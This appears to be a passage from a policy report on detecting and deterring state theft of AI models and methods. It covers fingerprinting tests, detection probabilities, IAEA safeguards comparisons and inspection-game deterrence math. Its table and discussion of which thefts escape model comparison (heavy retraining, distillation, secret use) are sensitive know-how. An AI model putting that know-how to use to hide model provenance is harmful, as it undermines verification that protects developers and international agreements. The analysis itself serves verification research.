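Many companies let customers query a model but do not release its weights. For such cases, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic et al., 2025) presents a test of whether two models' outputs are more alike than expected for unrelated models. Li and colleagues reran the test on 160 derived models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It identified 146 of the derived models (91%) and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair.

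The makers of the derived models in that test had openly named the original. A thief would try harder to hide the connection, so 91% is probably too optimistic for stolen models. Nikolic and colleagues warn that extensive changes can make the test miss a derived model, and that independently developed models may be similar enough to cause a false alarm.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests whether two services are running the same model by comparing how often each gives particular one-token answers. By this measure, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from a published Qwen model. The researchers stress that such a result can have innocent explanations and does not establish intent. When set so that its two error rates are equal, the method wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones, or about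 2,000 of the 27,060 false pairs tested.

The same study found that an Nvidia model, openly derived from Meta's Llama, looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model. Heavy further training had apparently erased its similarity to Llama.

Identifying the exact model that was copied is harder than identifying its family. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested five models whose parents were documented, ranking 33 candidates for each. The true parent came first for one model and second for the other four. An investigator with such results would know roughly where a stolen model came from, but perhaps not which version the thief had copied. One response is to name a set of possible sources with a controlled error rate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 50 candidates included two true relatives, its set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

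### Thefts that model comparison cannot find

All of these tests need access to the suspect model. If a state uses a stolen model only inside its own laboratories, outsiders have no weights or answers to compare.

| What the thief does | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the copied model with light changes | Usually works | Usually works |
| Sells access but hides the weights | Impossible | May work |
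| Retrains the copied model heavily | Often works, but a determined thief may defeat it | May fail |
| Keeps the copied model secret | Impossible | Impossible |
| Trains a new model with a stolen method | Finds nothing | Unlikely to find anything |
| Trains a new model on the victim's answers | Finds nothing | May show a resemblance |

Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even for models further trained on trillions of tokens. Bin Adil and Aamir are more cautious and exclude any opponent able to retrain a model on a large scale. A state that could steal from a leading developer might well have the computing power to do this, although retraining would use up part of what the theft saved.

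Comparing weights cannot reveal the theft of training methods. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starts and two sets of training data. Weight comparison linked the models that shared a random start, but not those that shared only the data. A model trained with a stolen recipe from a new random start would likewise appear unrelated to the victim's. Weight comparison also misses distillation, because the new model never contains any of the original's weights.

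### How much outsiders still need the victim

Interception and informants depend least on the victim. If an agency sees the stolen files on the thief's machines, it knows what the thief took without asking the developer. It may more often learn only that hackers have access to a company. The developer must then search its logs, which may no longer cover the start of the intrusion.

A seized server has the same weakness, because it may show where the hackers went but not what they copied. Tracing hackers from one company to another also requires a victim or agency to have noticed the first intrusion.

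Models can be compared even if the developer has noticed nothing, but the developer usually has to help, because the weights of the most valuable models are secret and only the developer can supply them. It might not have to hand over the whole model, since a trusted examiner could in principle compare fingerprints alone, and those that Bin Adil and Aamir use take up about 1.5 megabytes. A match would show where the weights came from, but not who took them, when, or on whose orders. To find that out, investigators would again turn to the developer's logs.

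Outsiders and victims tend to miss the same thefts, so their chances of noticing one are not independent. A spy who uses new tools, moves little data and never releases the result is hard for anyone to detect. Outsiders help most when the thief attacks many organisations or publishes a model built on stolen weights. If a state quietly uses a stolen method, the main hope of discovering the theft is an intercepted message or an informant, and no public figures show how often intelligence agencies obtain either.

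## From detection rates to the chance that a violation is caught

If a state steals AI technology once, the chance that someone detects the theft within a year and traces it to that state may be around 18%. The only measured input to this estimate is the median of 122 days that Mandiant reported for espionage cases in 2025. The other inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often thefts are never detected, how often victims don't disclose them, or how often investigators fail to identify the thief. Other plausible assumptions would give anything from almost zero to about 80%.

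### How the chance grows with time

Suppose that a hidden intruder is equally likely to come to light on any day. With a median of 122 days, half of the intruders are still hidden after 122 days, a quarter after 244 and an eighth after 366. The chance of detection within *t* days is then:

1 − 2^(−*t*/122)

This is about 0.57% a day. The rate applies only to thefts that are eventually detected, because Mandiant's cases include no others. An estimate for all thefts requires multiplying the result by the share that is ever detected.

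| Days since the break-in | Every theft eventually comes to light | Half never do | Four fifths never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 30 | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 90 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 365 | 87% | 44% | 17% |

The calculations below assume that half of all thefts never come to light. This is a round number chosen for illustration.

The formula also assumes an equal chance of discovery every day, which is too simple. In Verizon's older espionage cases, 17% of discoveries came within days and 39% took years, whereas the formula gives 4% in the first week and 13% after more than a year. Real cases are more spread out because clumsy intruders are found at once while the best hide for years. If Verizon's proportions still held and half of all thefts never came to light, the chance of discovery would be about 15% in the first month and 30% in the first year, instead of the formula's 8%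 and 44%. The formula may therefore understate the chance of discovery in the first weeks and overstate it for the whole year.

### Thieves who copy and leave

The full-year figure assumes that the intruder stays all year or leaves traces that are just as easy to notice. A thief who wants one document may need only an hour, and one who wants model weights can leave once the copy is complete. With the same daily chance of detection, a ten-day visit has about a 3% chance of ever being detected if all traces disappear when the thief leaves.

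Traces of an intrusion usually last longer than the intrusion itself. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has to allow for this when it plans inspections. According to its safeguards glossary, the chance of detecting an event combines the chance that inspectors look while the evidence still exists with the chance that they recognise it. The first depends on how often they look and how long the evidence lasts.

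Evidence of a hack lasts as long as the company keeps its logs. If it keeps them for 90 days and stays just as likely to notice something each day, it has 100 days to detect a ten-day intrusion, and the chance of detection rises from 3% to 22%. The 22% figure is optimistic, because an intruder who has left sets off no new alarms. If the daily chance falls to a tenth of its earlier level after the intruder leaves, the total is only about 5%.

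Deliberate searches can raise the chance of detection. Suppose a developer searches all its logs once a year on a random date, and recognises a theft half the time when the records still exist. If it keeps logs for 90 days, there is a 25% chance that the records still exist when it searches, so the chance of detection is about 12%. If it keeps logs for a year, or searches every 90 days, the chance of detection rises to about 50%. Keeping logs for longer helps little if nobody searches them, as Google found with Linwei Ding's uploads.

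### From detection to a proven violation

Detection within a year has a chance of 44% in this example. Suppose that the company reports 80% of the thefts it learns of, and that investigators trace 50% of the reported thefts to a state. The chance of a proven violation is then:

0.44 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.18

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to detection | 122 days | Mandiant's espionage cases, 2025 |
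| Equal chance of detection every day | – | Assumption |
| Share of thefts that ever come to light | 50% | Assumption |
| Share of detected thefts reported | 80% | Assumption |
| Share of reported thefts traced to a state | 50% | Assumption |

Each percentage has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. For example, investigators may trace most of the thefts that companies report but few of those they don't report, because companies are more willing to call the FBI when they already have a suspect. The overall share of traceable thefts would then be the wrong number to use.

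The example also assumes that a company that finds an intruder always realises what the intruder took. If the company recognised the theft of AI technology only three times in four, the result would fall from 18% to 13%. The one-year limit covers only detection, and reporting and attribution take more time. In Ding's case, more than two years passed between Google's call to the FBI and the verdict.

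### Adding what outsiders find

If victims detect a share *v* of thefts and outsiders independently detect a share *o*, the chance that at least one of them detects a given theft is:

1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *o*)

The formula should add to the 44% only outsiders' discoveries that never reach the victim, such as those an intelligence agency keeps secret. The 44% already includes cases in which the police or a security firm warned the victim, because Mandiant's median covers espionage cases however they came to light.

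Suppose such an agency detects 20% of thefts. If its detections are independent of the victim's, the chance that somebody detects a theft rises from 44% to 55%. If the agency detects only thefts that victims also detect, the chance stays at 44%.

The agency makes a larger difference to proof. It does not need the company to report anything, and if it is watching the thief's own network, it probably knows who the thief is. If it can attribute 90% of the thefts it sees, it proves 18% of all thefts by itself, about as many as are proved through the victims. Together, the two sources prove 32% of thefts if they are independent, and between 18% and 36% depending on how much they overlap. A modest intelligence source could therefore nearly double the chance of proof, but the government may keep the evidence to itself to protect that source.

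### Which input matters most

The inputs are multiplied, so halving any of the three percentages halves the result. The inputs matter to different degrees mainly because some are much more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and leaves out the secret agency. Its low and high values are again assumptions.

| Input | Value in the example | Low value and result | High value and result |
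|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for detection | 1 year | 30 days: 3% | No limit: 20% |
| Median time to detection | 122 days | 1 year: 10% | 30 days: 20% |
| Share that ever comes to light | 50% | 20%: 7% | 90%: 31% |
| Share reported | 80% | 40%: 9% | 100%: 22% |
| Share traced to a state | 50% | 10%: 4% | 90%: 32% |

The chance that a violation is caught depends most on the share of thefts that ever come to light and the share that investigators can attribute, which are also the hardest inputs to measure. The data on dwell time are much better, but dwell time matters less. Even if companies detected every visible intruder on the first day, the chance would rise only to 20%, because half the thefts would still never come to light.

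A law that made developers report every theft would also achieve little by itself, raising the chance of proof from 18% to 22%. Perfect attribution would raise it to 35%. But these gains depend on the starting values. If companies reported only 40% of thefts, a law that raised the share to 100% would more than double the chance of proof.

The chance would be about 0.04% with all five inputs at their low values and 81% with all five at their high values, so the 18% is only a worked example. The right figure depends on what the thief takes. If a developer watches its weights so well that 90% of thefts are discovered within days, the chance is about 36%. For a short document describing a training method, where perhaps 20% of thefts are ever discovered, it is about 7%.

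### Repeated thefts

A state that gets away with one theft has reason to try again, and each attempt is another opportunity to catch it. Proving a single theft would show that the state broke its pledge. If the chance of proving any one theft is 10% and the thefts are independent, the chance of proving at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Thefts by the same state are unlikely to be independent. If its hackers have found a kind of device that a developer doesn't monitor, they will probably use it every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer monitors the hackers' route, and a 20% chance of proof per theft if it does. The average chance of proof per theft is 10%, but the chance of proving at least one of ten thefts is 45%, compared with 65% if the thefts were independent. In the extreme case, the developer has a 10% chance of monitoring the route and would then prove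 every theft, so the state is no more likely to be caught after ten thefts than after one.

One discovery can also expose earlier thefts, as the tip about Ding did at Google. This helps establish how much a state took, but it does not make the first discovery more likely.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), by Bernhard von Stengel of the London School of Economics, analyses repeated violations mathematically. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material that together yield enough for a bomb. The thief can see when inspections take place, while the inspector learns of a theft only if it happens during an inspection. The inspector's best plan depends on how many periods and inspections remain, and does not require knowing whether earlier thefts succeeded, which is useful because a developer cannot know that either.

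In the same model, if the inspector commits to the plan in advance, the thief obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. The thief can count the inspections, so theft becomes a risk only after the last one. Similarly, if a developer searched its logs only on a known date each year, a well-informed thief would know when it was safest to steal.

### Time limits for nuclear material

These figures can be judged against the IAEA's goals, although AI has no agreed equivalent of the "significant quantity" on which those goals are based. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to build a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

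How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of its glossary, since superseded, set standard time limits for detecting the diversion of each kind of material and allowed longer ones for states in which the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared activity.

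| Material | Time limit for detection | Chance of detecting an AI theft in that time, if half never come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 1 month | 8% |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 3 months | 20% |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 1 year | 44% |

Stolen weights most resemble plutonium metal, because the thief can use them almost at once. A stolen training method is more like uranium that still needs enriching, since the thief has to train a model with it before gaining much.

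The current IAEA glossary, from 2022, lists three common levels of detection probability for planning inspections: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). An AI theft would have less than a 10% chance of being detected within the one-month limit. That chance would reach the "low" level at three months and still be below "medium" after a year. These figures cover only detection. Nuclear inspectors have less trouble with the later steps, because they report to their own agency and know which state holds the material they are checking.

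### Why inspectors can choose their detection rate

Nuclear inspectors can reach a chosen detection probability by checking more items. Suppose a store holds *N* containers with equal amounts of material, and a state would have to empty *k* of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors accept a probability β of missing the diversion, the IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is:

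*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*k*)), rounded up

If a state has 100 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, it would have to empty four to obtain 8 kilograms. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of detecting this must check 44 containers chosen at random. For a 50% chance they need to check 16, and for a 20% chance only 6. The state can't improve its odds by choosing particular containers, because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will check.

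This works because the inspectors have a complete list of the containers and can measure whether anything is missing. A hacked company has no list of thefts to sample from, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

A developer can partly achieve this by sampling machines instead. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and an intruder is active on five of them. By the same formula, examining 370 at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one of the five. If examining an affected machine reveals the intruder only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 64%. The IAEA similarly warns that inspectors may achieve a lower detection probability than they planned for, since it also depends on how reliably their measurements identify a falsified item.

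If the machine an intruder is using is missing from the developer's inventory, as the appliances used in the BRICKSTORM campaign often are, examining the listed machines has no chance of catching the intruder. The IAEA has had the same difficulty. It strengthened its system in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities at unlisted sites in some states. Its sampling formula gives reliable odds of detection only for material that a state has declared.

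### How large the penalty must be

Even a low chance of detection might deter theft if the penalty is severe enough. Game theorists study this with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models of an inspector checking whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may want to break. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental protection, according to *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir.

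The clearest example is in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), which considers a public transport passenger in Munich deciding whether to buy a ticket. Dodging the fare pays as long as the chance of a check multiplied by the fine is less than the fare. With an illustrative fare of €3 and fine of €60, inspectors have to check one passenger in 20 to remove the temptation. The real figures in Munich roughly fitted this rule, but in 1997 the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. An average detection rate can therefore overstate the chance of catching the most practised offenders, probably including a state's best hackers.

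For a state that steals, let *g* be the value of what it gains, *F* the penalty if someone proves the theft, and *p* the chance of proof. If the thief keeps what it took even when caught, theft does not pay if:

*p* × *F* > *g*

With *p*, the chance of proof, at 18%, the penalty has to be more than 5.6 times the gain. If a state kept stealing until a theft was proved, it would commit an average of 5.6 independent thefts, including the proved one, and the penalty would have to outweigh the gains from all of them.

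Avenhaus writes the condition for arms control slightly differently, using the net loss of a state whose violation the inspectors detect. At an 18% chance of detection, this net loss must be more than 4.6 times the gain from an undetected violation. If a detected thief keeps its gain, its net loss is the penalty minus that gain, so the penalty must again be more than 5.6 times the gain. If the victim could recover every copy, a penalty of 4.6 times the gain would be enough.

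| Chance of proof | Penalty needed if the thief keeps the gain | Penalty needed if the thief loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 times the gain | 32 times |
| 18% | 5.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 32% | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 0.1 times |

Recovering stolen files would thus help deterrence a great deal when the chance of proof is high but very little when it is low.

False accusations weaken deterrence, because a state that may suffer for a theft it did not commit has less to lose by stealing. Suppose an honest state is wrongly blamed 5% of the time, and the harm to it is half the net loss from a proven theft. In Avenhaus's model, the penalty needed to deter theft when the chance of catching it is 18% then rises from 5.6 to 6.3 times the gain. Relaxing the standard of proof to catch more thieves can therefore weaken deterrence if it also produces many more false accusations.

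### Speed and commitment

Some inspection games also model how soon the inspector finds a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time, the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. A violation discovered after that is discovered too late for effective verification, but it can still be punished, even years later. The prospect of late discovery can therefore still deter a thief who expects the accuser to care by then.

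In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation, and the violator's gain grows every day until the violation is discovered. Quick detection reduces the temptation because it limits the gain. This model fits a spy who reads a developer's messages for months, but it fits the copying of an AI model less well, since the thief has most of the benefit as soon as the copy is complete.

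Heavier penalties may also lead the inspector to inspect less. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple game in which the inspection rate settles at the gain from crime divided by the penalty, the same threshold as above. The crime rate depends only on what an inspection costs and what the inspector gains from catching someone. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the inspection rate and leaves the crime rate unchanged. Similarly, a developer that trusted sanctions to deter thieves might spend less on searching its logs.

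Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this trap by announcing a plan in advance and sticking to it. The other party then knows that obeying will not lead to fewer checks, and obeying becomes its best choice. For AI, developers would have to keep searching in years when they find nothing, and governments would have to convince each other that they would act on a proven theft even when it was diplomatically awkward.

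### Whether low odds can deter a state

The formula assumes that a state cares only about the average result. A smaller penalty would deter a more cautious state. For example, if the state minds a loss twice as much as it values an equal gain, the penalty needed at 18% falls from 5.6 to 3.3 times the gain. Governments may also act on suspicion, so a state could be punished for thefts that nobody proves. The fall in detected Chinese intrusions in 2015, when Washington was threatening sanctions, fits this more hopeful view, although better concealment might explain part of it.

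The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to have a significant deterrent effect, and a stronger one as its inspectors become better at detection, but calls the effect essentially impossible to quantify. According to the foreword to a later book, *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) can often work out the best inspection schedule from technical figures such as detection probabilities. But to say whether that schedule will deter anyone, they would also need to know how much the other side values the violation and fears the punishment, which are political questions.

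Low odds of detection may not be enough to deter a state from cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the benefits of breaking an AI agreement may appear very large, and plans for states that spend billions of dollars on evading detection. If such spending cuts a state's chance of exposure from 18% to 9%, the penalty needed to deter it doubles, to 11 times the gain.

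Penalties also have practical limits. If a stolen training method is worth $200 million to the thief, an 18% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the theft if sanctions cost the thief about $1.1 billion, which a large economy could impose. If a stolen model is worth $20 billion, the penalty has to exceed about $111 billion, and sanctions on that scale would also badly hurt the country imposing them. A state that expected the stolen model to give it a decisive military advantage might not fear any sanctions at all. A low chance of being caught is therefore more likely to deter thefts of moderate value than the thefts that worry governments most.

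Deterrence also depends on the thief's own estimate of its chances of being caught. A state with experienced hackers can estimate this better than its victims can, because it knows how many of its past intrusions led to no public accusation or visible response. If nine out of ten succeeded quietly, announcing a higher detection rate will not sway it. But it can't tell whether a foreign intelligence agency saw some of those nine and said nothing. A secret source therefore adds to deterrence only if the thief suspects it exists. A government can encourage that suspicion by occasionally revealing a discovery, at the risk of losing the source.
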